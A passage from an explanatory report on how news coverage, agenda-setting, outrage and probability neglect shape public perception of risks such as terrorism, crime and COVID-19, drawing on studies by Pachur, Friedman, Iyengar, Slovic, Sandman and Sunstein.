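Media coverage favored dramatic causes in all three countries, although the German evidence was weak when Pachur used his labels instead of the ratings. People's estimates favored dramatic causes only in the original American data, where the evidence was moderate. Across the three datasets, being dramatic raised a cause's position in media coverage by about 0.26, or ten places in a list of 41, but raised its position in people's estimates by about 0.03, or one place.

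The Swiss result is especially hard to explain with the standard account. Participants could recall more dramatic deaths from the media than the true frequencies would justify, but their estimates were not distorted to match. Pachur infers that people notice where their examples come from and discount those from the news.

Pachur suggests that people may rely instead on deaths among people they know, which all three studies had asked about. After allowing for actual death rates, causes that had killed more of the participants' acquaintances ranked higher in their estimates, with a Bayes factor of about 120. For media coverage the factor was 0.17, which Pachur calls strong evidence against a link, though it is only moderate on his own scale. Relying on acquaintances makes sense because deaths among them followed national death rates more closely than media coverage did, though only slightly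 more closely in Germany.

People can't judge terrorism this way, however, because almost no American knows anyone killed by terrorists. For a danger that rare, people have to rely on the news or general knowledge.

### How well the conclusion holds up

Pachur's labels are biased toward the original finding. He took some of them from the passages where Lichtenstein and colleagues listed the causes that participants had most overestimated and underestimated, so the labels were bound to fit the 1978 guesses to some extent. The separate ratings of drama avoid this problem and led to the same conclusions.

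Besides the European samples, Pachur's search found eight datasets without a media measure, all of them American, which he analyzed in an appendix. They came from five articles published between 1983 and 2020 and had 949 participants in all. He tested each dataset twice, once with his labels and once with the ratings. Ten of the 16 tests gave moderate evidence that drama had no effect on estimates, and the other six were inconclusive. The 1978 result therefore looks unusual even among American studies.

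But when Pachur pooled all 11 datasets, the case against an effect weakened. The Bayes factors were 0.40 with the labels and 0.67 with the ratings, both inconclusive. The estimated effect of the ratings was small but positive, and its 95 percent interval excluded zero. *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), a press release from Pachur's university, TUM, presents the additional studies as further confirmation. This is too strong, because the studies are good evidence against a large distortion but do not rule out a small one.

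More participants would help less than one might expect, because Pachur averaged the answers within each study before analyzing them. A study of 40 causes supplies 40 data points whether 50 or 5,000 people took part. Averaging could also hide a minority of heavy news consumers whose estimates follow news coverage. Pachur replies that the German and Swiss researchers reached similar conclusions when they analyzed each participant separately. A direct test would compare people who follow the news closely with people who ignore it, or randomly assign the news that participants see.

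Ranks can also hide large errors. In the 1978 data, participants guessed that heart disease killed 25,900 people a year when it killed 738,000, which was too low by a factor of 28, but heart disease fell only from 40th place to 37th. Pachur acknowledges that his measure is conservative. He preferred ranks partly because some causes had no deaths or no coverage in the European data. Researchers normally use logarithms for such skewed numbers, but zero has no logarithm.

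A bigger limitation for this report is that the list of causes of death leaves out terrorism, war and new epidemics. In 1978 the researchers deliberately excluded causes that fluctuate widely from year to year, as these do, and every later study in Pachur's analysis has the same omission.

### A wider list of dangers

Friedman's 2017 survey included terrorism, war and pandemics among its 100 risks. About 1,100 of his 3,000 respondents judged which of two risks killed more Americans, and he compared their answers with the number of times American newspapers had mentioned each risk. They chose correctly 72 percent of the time, both overall and for the most heavily covered tenth of the risks. Friedman reasoned that if coverage distorted beliefs, people would be least accurate about the risks covered most. Accuracy was 65 percent for terrorism and 88 percent for cancer.

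Accuracy is a poor test of this kind of bias, though. Respondents ranked homicide 9th for deaths when it was actually 28th, but that mistake leads to a wrong answer only when they compare homicide with a deadlier risk that they think is less deadly. Someone who overestimates the number of murders still gives the right answer when comparing homicide with a less deadly risk, such as lightning or lupus.

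It is more informative to ask whether people think heavily covered risks are deadlier than equally deadly risks with little coverage. Friedman's published correlations allow a rough calculation. Perceived deaths had a correlation of 0.82 with actual deaths and 0.48 with newspaper mentions, while mentions and actual deaths had a correlation of 0.22. The standard formula for removing the influence of actual deaths gives:

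(0.48 − 0.82 × 0.22) ÷ √((1 − 0.82²) × (1 − 0.22²)) ≈ 0.54

Among risks with similar death tolls, people tended to think that the ones in the news killed more. The exact strength of this link is uncertain because Friedman may have calculated the 0.22 correlation on a different scale from the other two, but that correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 for the link to disappear.

This doesn't prove that coverage changed anyone's mind. Newspapers and respondents could both be reacting to something else, such as the many assaults and overdoses that people survive. Obscure dangers probably also explain part of the link, and for these, judging by the lack of coverage makes people's estimates more accurate. Solar flares had the fewest mentions of any risk, and respondents were right about them 92 percent of the time, apparently because they assumed that something they never hear about can't be killing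 many people.

Friedman's results and Pachur's are easier to reconcile if coverage has a modest effect on estimates. Respondents ranked terrorism 51st of the 100 risks by number of deaths when it was 73rd, and some of that gap may just be the usual tendency to overestimate rare causes. Terrorism gets thousands of times more coverage than its share of deaths would warrant, so if readers absorbed the news uncritically, the error would probably be larger than 22 places. Most people evidently know that heart disease kills far more Americans than terrorists do. The toll of COVID-19 was harder to estimate because the disease was new and the numbers changed every week, and many Americans got the basic figures badly wrong.

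### Fear without miscounting

Coverage could still affect how people feel about a danger even if it barely changes their estimates of the toll. Friedman's survey also asked respondents which of two risks worried them more. Worry correlated more strongly with newspaper mentions (0.59) than with actual deaths (0.37), whereas perceived deaths followed actual deaths much more closely than they followed mentions. Terrorism ranked second of the 100 risks for worry, behind cancer and ahead of heart disease.

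Pachur limits his conclusion to estimates of frequency and accepts that the media can influence public concern and how risky a danger feels. He describes the evidence on perceived risk as mixed. A 1986 comparison found that Americans' and Hungarians' perceptions of risk differed in ways that matched differences in their news, but a study from the 1990s that followed changes over time found no link between coverage and perceived risk.

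Worry and coverage could also go together because editors choose stories that already frighten their readers. Experiments on attention offer some evidence that coverage increases worry too. Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2020), in *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception*, argue that merely paying attention to an environmental risk makes it seem more severe, partly because attention increases fear. If the same is true of terrorism or a new virus, weeks of front-page stories could make the danger seem more severe to readers even if their estimates of how many people it kills stay the same.

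## How news coverage makes an issue seem urgent

Heavy coverage of an issue also leads people to rate it as more important, an effect that researchers call agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. After a week of reports on terrorism, a viewer might be more likely to name terrorism when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem. The theory does not address whether the viewer would also think terrorism is more common.

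### Comparing coverage with polls

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first empirical test during the 1968 presidential campaign and published it in 1972. They asked uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day, and compared the answers with a month of coverage in the newspapers, newsmagazines and network broadcasts available there. The voters' ranking of issues closely matched the ranking in the news. In a later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 published studies of the effect. Most comparisons of news and public rankings give a correlation of 0.5 or higher. These correlations, like Friedman's newspaper counts, don't show that coverage caused the concern.

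To judge whether the attention makes sense, researchers also need a measure of the problem itself. Funkhouser (1973), in *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, concluded that issues prominent in the news during the 1960s had not necessarily deserved the attention when they received it. A companion article by Funkhouser compared coverage with both public opinion and the realities behind the issues, and disputed the assumption that the media give a useful picture of events. McCombs reports a correlation of 0.78 over the decade between newsmagazine coverage and answers to Gallup's most important problem question. If opinion follows coverage that closely and the coverage is badly timed, the public will be alarmed at the wrong times too. But deciding when an issue deserves attention is partly a matter of judgment, because nobody can measure the size of the civil rights problem in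 1963 the way one counts deaths from heart disease.

Michael MacKuen later found that public concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation rose and fell with national coverage over two decades. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) cite this result with approval in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, but they wanted stronger evidence that coverage caused the concern, so they altered television newscasts in experiments.

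### The altered newscasts

The team paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch the evening news in converted offices at Yale University on four consecutive days. Participants thought they were evaluating news programs and watching recordings of the previous night's broadcast. In fact, the researchers had cut some stories and added real reports from a television archive. One group, for example, saw repeated stories about weak American defenses, while another saw none. Everyone rated eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last. The first experiment took place in November 1980 and the second in February 1981.

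| Experiment and topic | Viewers | Coverage of the topic | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, defense | 13 | 4 stories, 18 minutes | 6th to 2nd |
| 1981, defense | 15 | 5 stories, 17 minutes | 6th to 4th |
| 1981, pollution | 14 | 5 stories, 15 minutes | 5th to 2nd |
| 1981, inflation | 15 | 8 stories, 21 minutes | no significant effect |

Among viewers who saw no defense stories in 1980, the rank of defense stayed about the same. The ranks come from a score between 4 and 20 that combined four questions: how important the problem was, whether the federal government should do more about it even if that meant higher taxes, how much the person cared about it, and how often they talked about it. After adjusting for the earlier ratings, defense scored about 1.7 points higher among viewers of the defense stories than among the 15 people in the control group. The question about taxes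 comes close to measuring risk priority, but because the score combines all four answers, nobody can tell whether viewers wanted to spend more on defense or were just talking about it more.

The groups were very small, and the researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of five to ten people rather than individuals. People in a session watched together and sometimes chatted, so 28 viewers provided fewer than 28 independent results. The comparison was also more extreme than in ordinary life, because the control group saw no defense stories and everyone had agreed not to watch national news at home. Still, the effect appeared in both defense groups and the pollution group. About 15 minutes of television, spread over several days, was enough to make a problem seem more important a day later. The researchers did not test how long the change lasted.

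Iyengar and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on memory, which helps distinguish agenda-setting from the availability heuristic. Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not rate the problem as more important. The correlations were slightly negative (−0.13 in 1980 and −0.20 in 1981), and neither differed significantly from zero. Viewers' objections to the stories mattered more than their memory of them. The more objections viewers listed, the less their ratings rose (a correlation of −0.40), and politically knowledgeable viewers objected the most. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require viewers to remember many examples, which fits Friedman's finding that newspaper coverage was associated more with worry than with beliefs about death tolls.

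The added stories also changed how people judged the president, an effect known as priming. In 1981, viewers' ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defense correlated at 0.88 with their ratings of his overall performance if they had seen the defense stories, and at 0.53 if they hadn't. Correlations from groups this small are unstable, and in 1980 the pattern reversed for ratings of Carter's competence. But if priming is real, heavy coverage of a threat can affect whom people blame as well as what they worry about.

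### When real conditions matter

The inflation stories did not raise concern, even though that group saw the most coverage. Participants had given inflation an average score of 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment began, so their concern had little room to rise. Prices were climbing fast at the time, and people could tell without watching the news.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, found the best support for agenda-setting on issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy and government scandals. Most Americans have no direct experience of terrorism, cyberattacks, foreign wars or an epidemic in its first weeks, whereas most families have some experience of heart disease.

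Events also influence the news. In a 1985 study, Roy Behr and Iyengar compared television coverage with economic conditions and found that the conditions partly determined what the networks covered. A simple correlation between coverage and concern therefore includes some effects of the events themselves.

Heavy coverage does not always make the public consider an issue important. McCombs describes the reporting on President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky as a spectacular failure to set the public's agenda, because most Americans considered the scandal irrelevant to how well Clinton governed. He argues that the news most influences people who find a topic relevant but feel unsure about it. The correlation between voters' ranking of issues and television's was 0.05 among those with little of this "need for orientation" and 0.55 among those with a great deal of it. A new virus is both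 relevant and poorly understood, so by this reasoning coverage of it should have an unusually strong effect.

The tone of coverage also affects how urgent an issue seems. Before the German election of 1990, the tabloid Bild ran more and more stories on the problems of the former East Germany, but its readers came to see those problems as less important. Weaver and colleagues cite the explanation that the stories were full of optimistic predictions. Counting articles doesn't measure tone, and the negative tone of American COVID-19 coverage may have raised concern more than the number of stories alone would have.

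### Competition for attention

Few people can keep more than a handful of national problems in mind, and a front page has room for only a few stories. A new issue can therefore lower the standing of others even if those issues have not changed. Some of this results from the ranking itself. When defense moved from sixth to second place in the 1980 experiment, it pushed four other problems down the list, even if viewers cared about them as much as before. Viewers of the defense stories may also have become less concerned about other problems, since they lowered their ratings of five of the seven relative to the control group, but none of those differences was large enough to rule out chance.

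Newsrooms face the same limits. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in 271,854 articles published by 17 national news outlets in the United States between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat" or "safety". A computer program sorted the articles into 32 topics according to which words tended to occur together, and the researchers then searched for days of unusually heavy coverage.

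Two sequences of events stood out in those two decades. After September 11, articles about the risks of air travel increased by 290 percent, and attention then shifted to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. News about geopolitical risks grew by 126 percent between 2000 and 2003. During the COVID-19 outbreak, news about health risks grew by 2,368 percent, and the pandemic then became part of the coverage of schools, jobs and sports.

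Bryce and colleagues say in their abstract that both the "War on Terror" and COVID-19 reduced news coverage of other risks, but their article supports this only for COVID-19. It reports that coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health fell as the pandemic came to dominate the news, though it gives no figures for the declines. The researchers also show that coverage of terrorism and war grew enormously during the "War on Terror", but they don't identify any other risk that got less coverage as a result.

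Even for COVID-19 the displacement was limited, since the outlets increased their total risk news by 72 percent. Articles on job security increased by 255 percent and those on children's education by 216 percent, mostly because the pandemic affected both. The reported declines were all in health news, which suggests that health reporters had to choose between subjects while their newspapers as a whole did not. Some of the apparent decline may also come from the sorting method, since the program could easily have counted a story about drug overdoses during lockdown as one about infectious disease. Bryce and colleagues did not study readers, so their data can't show whether Americans became less concerned about opioids.

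### How alarm feeds on itself

News coverage often produces events that lead to more coverage. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and others called this process the social amplification of risk. Bryce and colleagues explain that it has two stages. In the first, journalists, officials and ordinary people hear of an event that suggests something is wrong, select parts of the story, add their own interpretations and pass it on. In the second, their reaction has effects such as boycotts, protests, economic losses and stricter regulation, which can reach people and industries far from the original event.

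Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain why the people passing the story along might come to agree with one another. In an availability cascade, each person who expresses a belief makes it seem more plausible to the next. This is driven partly by an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a danger assume that others know more and adopt their view. It is also driven by a reputational cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately believe.

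Suppose a stranger kills a jogger in a city park. Every local station leads with the story, and none mentions the dozens of people who die of heart disease and cancer in the city that day. Reporters start looking for similar cases, and they cover a mugging in another park, which they would have ignored a week earlier, as further evidence that the parks are dangerous. Residents who have never seen a crime statistic notice that their neighbors are worried and conclude that there must be a reason. Others have doubts but say nothing, because they don't want to sound callous about a murder.

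By now several people have something to gain from the alarm. A candidate for mayor promises more police, and a company that sells security cameras offers interviews. Kuran and Sunstein call such people "availability entrepreneurs" and stress that their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. The city council then holds a hearing, which also gets news coverage, and viewers take it as a sign that the problem is serious. Residents are now more frightened than they were on the day of the killing, although nobody else has been murdered.

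An informational cascade changes people's beliefs about risk, though Pachur's results give some reason to doubt that coverage greatly distorts beliefs about the frequency of deaths. A reputational cascade can occur without changing what people believe. Everyone in the city could privately know that the parks are fairly safe while the public conversation grows more indignant. An anonymous survey about the number of murders would then detect little of that indignation.

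Strong reactions to a single event are sometimes justified. The first death from an unknown virus matters mainly for what it reveals about the deaths that could follow. Bryce and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred. Any such criterion would need an agreed estimate of the hazard. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems, but their main examples are cases they consider costly errors, including the scares over chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, and over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. Because they chose these cases to illustrate harm, we can't use them to estimate how often cascades mislead the public.

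The amplification framework also covers the opposite case, attenuation, in which a large risk draws little notice. Journalists may play down a danger or never report it, so nobody organizes a campaign and no official has to respond, which leaves journalists with even less to report. Heart disease is a likely example, since it receives about a tenth of the coverage that its share of deaths would imply. Attenuation is harder to study than alarm because it leaves no hearings or headlines to count. The decline in opioid coverage during the pandemic is a rare case that researchers observed. Coverage fell because another danger took over the news, even though the opioid problem had not eased.

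### Crime as a test case

Crime is a good test of these ideas because pollsters have asked about it for decades and the police keep records. In Texas, the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 percent in 1992 to more than a third in 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Salma Ghanem compared the poll results with crime coverage in Texas newspapers. According to Weaver and colleagues, the amount of coverage had a correlation of 0.70 with later public concern. The correlation was 0.78 for stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person, such as robberies in broad daylight, while gang fights and murders in New York did not worry Texans much.

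In this study, the coverage came before the concern, which makes it more likely that the coverage caused it. The timing doesn't prove this, because politicians who campaigned on crime could have influenced both the newspapers and the voters.

The Texas poll measured importance, while Gallup regularly asks whether there is more crime in the United States than a year ago, a belief that can be checked against records. The Pew Research Center noted in 2024 that at least 60 percent of Americans said crime had increased in 23 of the 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, a period in which violent crime fell by nearly half and property crime fell further.

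Americans are more likely to say that crime is rising nationally than where they live. In 2022, 78 percent said it had risen nationally and 56 percent said it had risen locally, a record for the local question, according to Gallup's *Record-High 56% in U.S. Perceive Local Crime Has Increased*. By 2025, Gallup found, the figures had fallen to 49 percent nationally and 30 percent locally. The gap is consistent with people judging their own area partly by experience and the rest of the country by the news, but it could also reflect a general tendency to think that things are worse elsewhere.

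*Americans' Experiences With Local Crime News* (Pew Research Center, 2024), a survey of 5,146 adults, provides more direct evidence on the role of news. Among people who often get news about local crime, 33 percent were extremely or very concerned that crime in their community would affect them or their family, compared with 19 percent of those who sometimes get it and 10 percent of those who rarely or never do.

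These percentages do not show that the news made anyone worry. Pew Research Center cautions that people who are already worried may seek out more crime news. People in high-crime neighborhoods also have good reason both to follow the news and to be concerned, without either causing the other. "News" also had a broad meaning in the survey, since 71 percent of Americans said they often or sometimes hear about local crime from friends, family and neighbors, and 70 percent from local news outlets. The question was about personal concern, and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Perception and Reality* distinguishes fear of crime, which usually centers on a person's own vulnerability, from the belief that crime has risen.

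National crime figures have improved a great deal since 2023. Deseret News (2025) reports that murder began to fall that year after rising steeply during the pandemic. According to the crime analyst Jeff Asher, every type of violent and property crime declined in 2025. Asher (2026) notes in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* that 46 percent of Americans thought crime was rising in November 2026, the lowest share since 2001.

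| Gallup poll | All adults who say US crime rose (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | about 90 | 58 |
| 2024 | 64 | 90 | 29 |
| 2025 | 49 | just over half | above 29 |
| 2026 | 46 | 35 | 45 |

Donald Trump's return to the White House in 2025 is a likelier explanation for the improvement than better information. If people had noticed that crime had fallen, Democrats should have become more optimistic after 2024 along with Republicans, but they became more pessimistic. The Marshall Project (2025), a newsroom that covers criminal justice, found the same pattern in earlier Gallup data. Republicans were more likely to think crime was rising under Obama and Biden than under Bush and Trump, while Democrats were more likely to think so under Bush and Trump.

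Coverage could still contribute to these swings, since partisan outlets may emphasize crime more when the other party is in power. But Pew found that Republicans and Democrats get local crime news from most sources at similar rates, and in 2023 the New York Times and Fox News devoted similar shares of their coverage to homicide. Party loyalty explains less about the decades before. It makes one party more pessimistic as the other becomes more optimistic, so it can't easily account for majorities of 60 percent or more under presidents of both parties. A steady supply of crime stories, whatever the crime rate, is a more likely explanation for that long-running error, although no one has run the experiment that would prove it.

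## Why some dangers anger people more than deadlier ones

News coverage only partly explains why some dangers seem so urgent. In the two years before Friedman's 2017 survey, American newspapers mentioned war far more often than terrorism, yet his respondents ranked terrorism 3rd of 100 risks for federal spending and war 24th. Across all the risks, newspaper mentions correlated with spending priorities at 0.55, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation (0.55²). Much of the rest may come from traits of the dangers themselves, such as how much people dread them and whether they can blame someone for them.

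### How experts and laypeople rated 30 hazards

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked four groups how risky they considered 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and swimming to handguns and nuclear power. Three groups were laypeople (students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of a civic club called the Active Club), and the fourth was made up of experts. Everyone ranked the items by risk, then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky got 200.

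The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. Students and League members considered nuclear power the riskiest item. The experts rated it much lower, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the laypeople did.

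Laypeople can estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, according to a later review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Their ratings of "risk" also reflect other concerns, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations, so ignorance of the death tolls does not explain the whole gap.

The researchers measured the potential for catastrophe by asking people how many times more deaths each hazard would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it in the following year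 were about 2 million to 1. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because respondents may have included later deaths from cancer. Still, laypeople evidently disagreed with the technical assessment about how bad the worst year could be, as well as with the experts about what "risk" means.

All four groups also rated the 30 items on nine scales, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much they dread it. Many of these ratings overlapped. For example, risks that people face voluntarily also tended to seem controllable and well understood. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines overlapping scales, to reduce the nine to two. One mainly reflects dread, and the other reflects how poorly people understand the risk. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of all nine scales, while X-rays,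 which also involve radiation, seemed more familiar and less dreadful.

The dread scale was the more important of the two. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored for dread, the riskier laypeople considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In *Rating the Risks*, the team could predict the ratings of students and League members almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. But dread may not be a separate cause, because someone who says she dreads nuclear power and then calls it very risky may be reporting the same feeling twice.

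The nine characteristics also left out blame, including whether somebody had caused the harm on purpose. The 30 items did not include terrorism or any disease. Johnson and Tversky later asked people directly which hazards on a different list of 18 were similar. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, even though homicide had scored very differently on the rating scales. They seem to treat violence as its own category, which ratings of dread and familiarity do not capture.

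### Sandman's outrage factors

Sandman took blame into account. His 1993 book lists 12 main features that provoke outrage. Many of them resemble the psychometric scales. The table below applies Sandman's features to the September 11 attacks and to COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. The entries are judgments, not survey results.

| Feature that provokes outrage | September 11 attacks | COVID-19, spring 2020 |
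|---|---|---|
| People did not choose the risk | Yes | Mostly, especially for people who couldn't work from home |
| It is human-made, not natural | Yes | Disputed |
| It is exotic | Yes | Yes, but less so each month |
| It is memorable | Extremely | Somewhat, without one defining scene |
| People dread it | Yes | Yes |
| It kills many people at once | Yes | No, deaths were spread over months |
| Nobody understands it well | Partly, since more attacks seemed possible | Yes |
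| Other people control it | Yes | Partly, since people could avoid contact |
| It is unfair | Yes | Yes, older and poorer people suffered more |
| It is morally wrong | Yes, it was mass murder | Not the virus itself |
| People distrust those in charge | Not much at first | Varied by party |
| Those in charge don't respond to concerns | Not much at first | Varied by place |

The attacks have nearly all the features that concern the danger itself, and the hijackers gave people someone to blame. Americans angry about COVID-19 could direct their anger at officials or neighbors who ignored the rules, but hardly at the virus.

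Deaths spread over time also seem to provoke less fear than deaths that happen all at once. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts plane crashes with heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time and in different places. COVID-19 killed far more people than any terrorist attack has, but most of them died out of public view.

Whether people choose a risk was one of the first features researchers studied. In 1969 Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of several industries and activities and concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefits. His method assumed that society had reached roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. Later questionnaires reviewed by Slovic and colleagues did not rely on that assumption.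 They suggested that control, fairness, familiarity and the potential for catastrophe also affect which risks people accept.

Sandman's list is better at explaining reactions afterward than at predicting them, because nobody knows how much each feature counts. If Americans had been angrier about COVID-19 than about September 11, one could explain it by the uncertainty, the unfairness and the distrust of officials in the right-hand column.

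### Sunstein on terrorism and climate change

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), Kuran's coauthor on availability cascades, offered a more specific explanation of why the United States had reacted aggressively to terrorism but done very little about climate change. The Iraq War alone had cost the country more than the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, was expected to cost.

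Sunstein assumes that people weigh costs against benefits intuitively. They believe that strong measures against terrorism will soon make them much safer at an acceptable cost, but that strong measures against climate change will do little for Americans in the near future. They aren't willing to pay much for those climate measures.

Sunstein argues that several biases affect how people judge terrorism and climate change. After September 11, Americans could easily picture another attack, which made one seem likely, an effect known as the availability heuristic. A frightening image also leads people to ignore how improbable the event is, which he calls probability neglect. Terrorism provokes outrage because it has an identifiable villain who intends to kill, whereas greenhouse gases come from billions of people going about their lives. Finally, people are shortsighted, and most of the benefits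 of cutting emissions come later.

In the newspaper column *Why the apathy on climate change*, Sunstein (2013) added that warming is gradual and that the idea of a warmer climate doesn't produce anger or disgust. He thought the public had been easier to mobilize against ozone depletion because people feared a huge rise in skin cancer. Spray cans and refrigerators gave people little to be angry at either, so the ozone example suggests that fear can sometimes mobilize people when anger doesn't.

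Comparing terrorism with climate change can't show which of these explanations matters most, because the two threats differ in all of these ways at once. The Iraq War is also a poor measure of what people would pay to prevent terrorism, since its supporters had other reasons for it. The belief that cutting emissions would bring Americans few benefits in the near future may have been correct, because other countries share the benefits, many of which take decades to arrive.

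The two parties also disagree too much for a universal bias to be the whole explanation. Friedman found that Democrats ranked climate change 6th of 100 risks for spending while Republicans ranked it 69th, even though both presumably have the same trouble imagining gradual change.

### Experiments on probability neglect

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Terrorists benefit from this because they can create far more fear than the expected harm of their attacks justifies.

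In the best-known experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports that the median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent. People offered only 1.43 times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

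These answers imply very different values for avoiding the same shock. If people valued avoiding a risk in proportion to its probability, an offer of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance would mean that avoiding a guaranteed shock was worth $700 to them. An offer of $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance would mean it was worth only about $10. When the researchers replaced the shock with a $20 penalty, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the 99 percent chance as the 1 percent chance, which is much closer to the 99-to-1 ratio of the probabilities.

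Emotion may not be the only reason for the difference. A $20 penalty is already in dollars, so people can work out how much to pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of it. They don't know how to put a dollar value on an electric shock, so they might offer a modest amount whatever the probability, even if the prospect hardly frightens them.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser tried to separate the effects of emotion and probability by asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read about a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others about a risk of 1 in a million. Half of the descriptions called the cancer "very gruesome and intensely painful". At Harvard in 2008, students who read the plain description offered an average of $241 to remove the larger risk and $59 for the smaller one. With the gruesome description, the averages were $250 and $211, so a tenfold difference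 in risk changed the average offer by only $39.

The experiment was very small, with 13 to 19 students in each group whose size is legible in the results, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser say an earlier version in Chicago was too small for firm conclusions. Even the plain description produced a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, so people also give probability too little weight when nobody tries to frighten them, although just mentioning cancer might have frightened them.

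In another experiment, Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) tested outrage more directly by comparing reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. Radon can also cause cancer, but there is no company to blame for it. When the probability and consequences were identical, people felt more threatened by nuclear waste and were more determined to act. Probability affected their reactions to radon, but they reacted the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in a million.

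The same experiment suggests that people do not ignore probability altogether. Sandman and colleagues wrote that outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, so the difference in risk did have an effect. Heart disease kills tens of thousands of times as many Americans in a typical year as terrorism, and if people react to probability at all, they should notice a difference that large.

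### Friedman's survey of 100 risks

Friedman's evidence suggests that people do notice which dangers are deadlier, but set priorities by what they consider fair and what they think government is for. In June and July 2017, the polling company Qualtrics surveyed 3,000 adults online about his list of 100 risks. Of these, 69 had each killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. The other 31 were catastrophes and natural disasters, from floods and pandemics to nuclear war, artificial intelligence and extraterrestrials.

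Each respondent made 60 comparisons between pairs of randomly chosen risks, such as terrorism and asthma. The questions covered nine dimensions, and each respondent answered questions on up to four of them. One question asked which risk was more unfair to the people it harms. Three asked which risk the federal government should spend more money to reduce, which it should spend an extra $1 billion on, and which it bears more responsibility for reducing. The other five asked which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, had caused more harm overall, could do more harm in a disastrous year, was more likely to get worse, and worried the respondent more.

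Friedman then scored each risk by the share of comparisons it won. Terrorism scored 0.80 for spending priority, meaning respondents chose it over a random alternative 80 percent of the time. Forced choices prevent people from calling everything a top priority, but they show only how people rank the risks, so they can hide large errors about the size of each risk.

The main result comes from a regression that estimates how closely each judgment goes with spending priority when the others are held constant. Unfairness to victims had a coefficient of 0.41 and government responsibility 0.34, compared with 0.11 for perceived harm. If one risk won 10 percentage points more of the unfairness comparisons than another but matched it on everything else, it would win about 4 points more of the spending comparisons. The same advantage in perceived harm would add about 1 point, an estimate not clearly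 different from zero.

| Risk (rank out of 100) | Spending priority | Perceived deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 3 | 17 | 36 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 85 | 9 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks | 17 | 90 | 34 | 4 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 29 | 22 | 60 | 39 |
| Pandemics and plagues | 37 | 82 | 15 | 19 |
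| Climate change | 38 | 89 | 78 | 28 |
| Smoking | 45 | 1 | 72 | 35 |

Respondents thought smoking killed more Americans than anything else on the list, but they ranked it only 45th for spending. They also considered it one of the less unfair risks, presumably because smokers choose to smoke. But they gave cancer and heart disease the highest priority, so the public's stated priorities match the death toll more closely than news coverage does.

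Pandemics ranked 82nd for perceived deaths, which was accurate, because Friedman counted no American deaths from pandemics in the year he used. Their higher priority, 37th, reflects how unfair they seemed and how responsible people thought the government was for preventing them. A simpler version of his regression, which uses only three judgments, shows how this works:

Predicted priority = −0.066 + 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × responsibility

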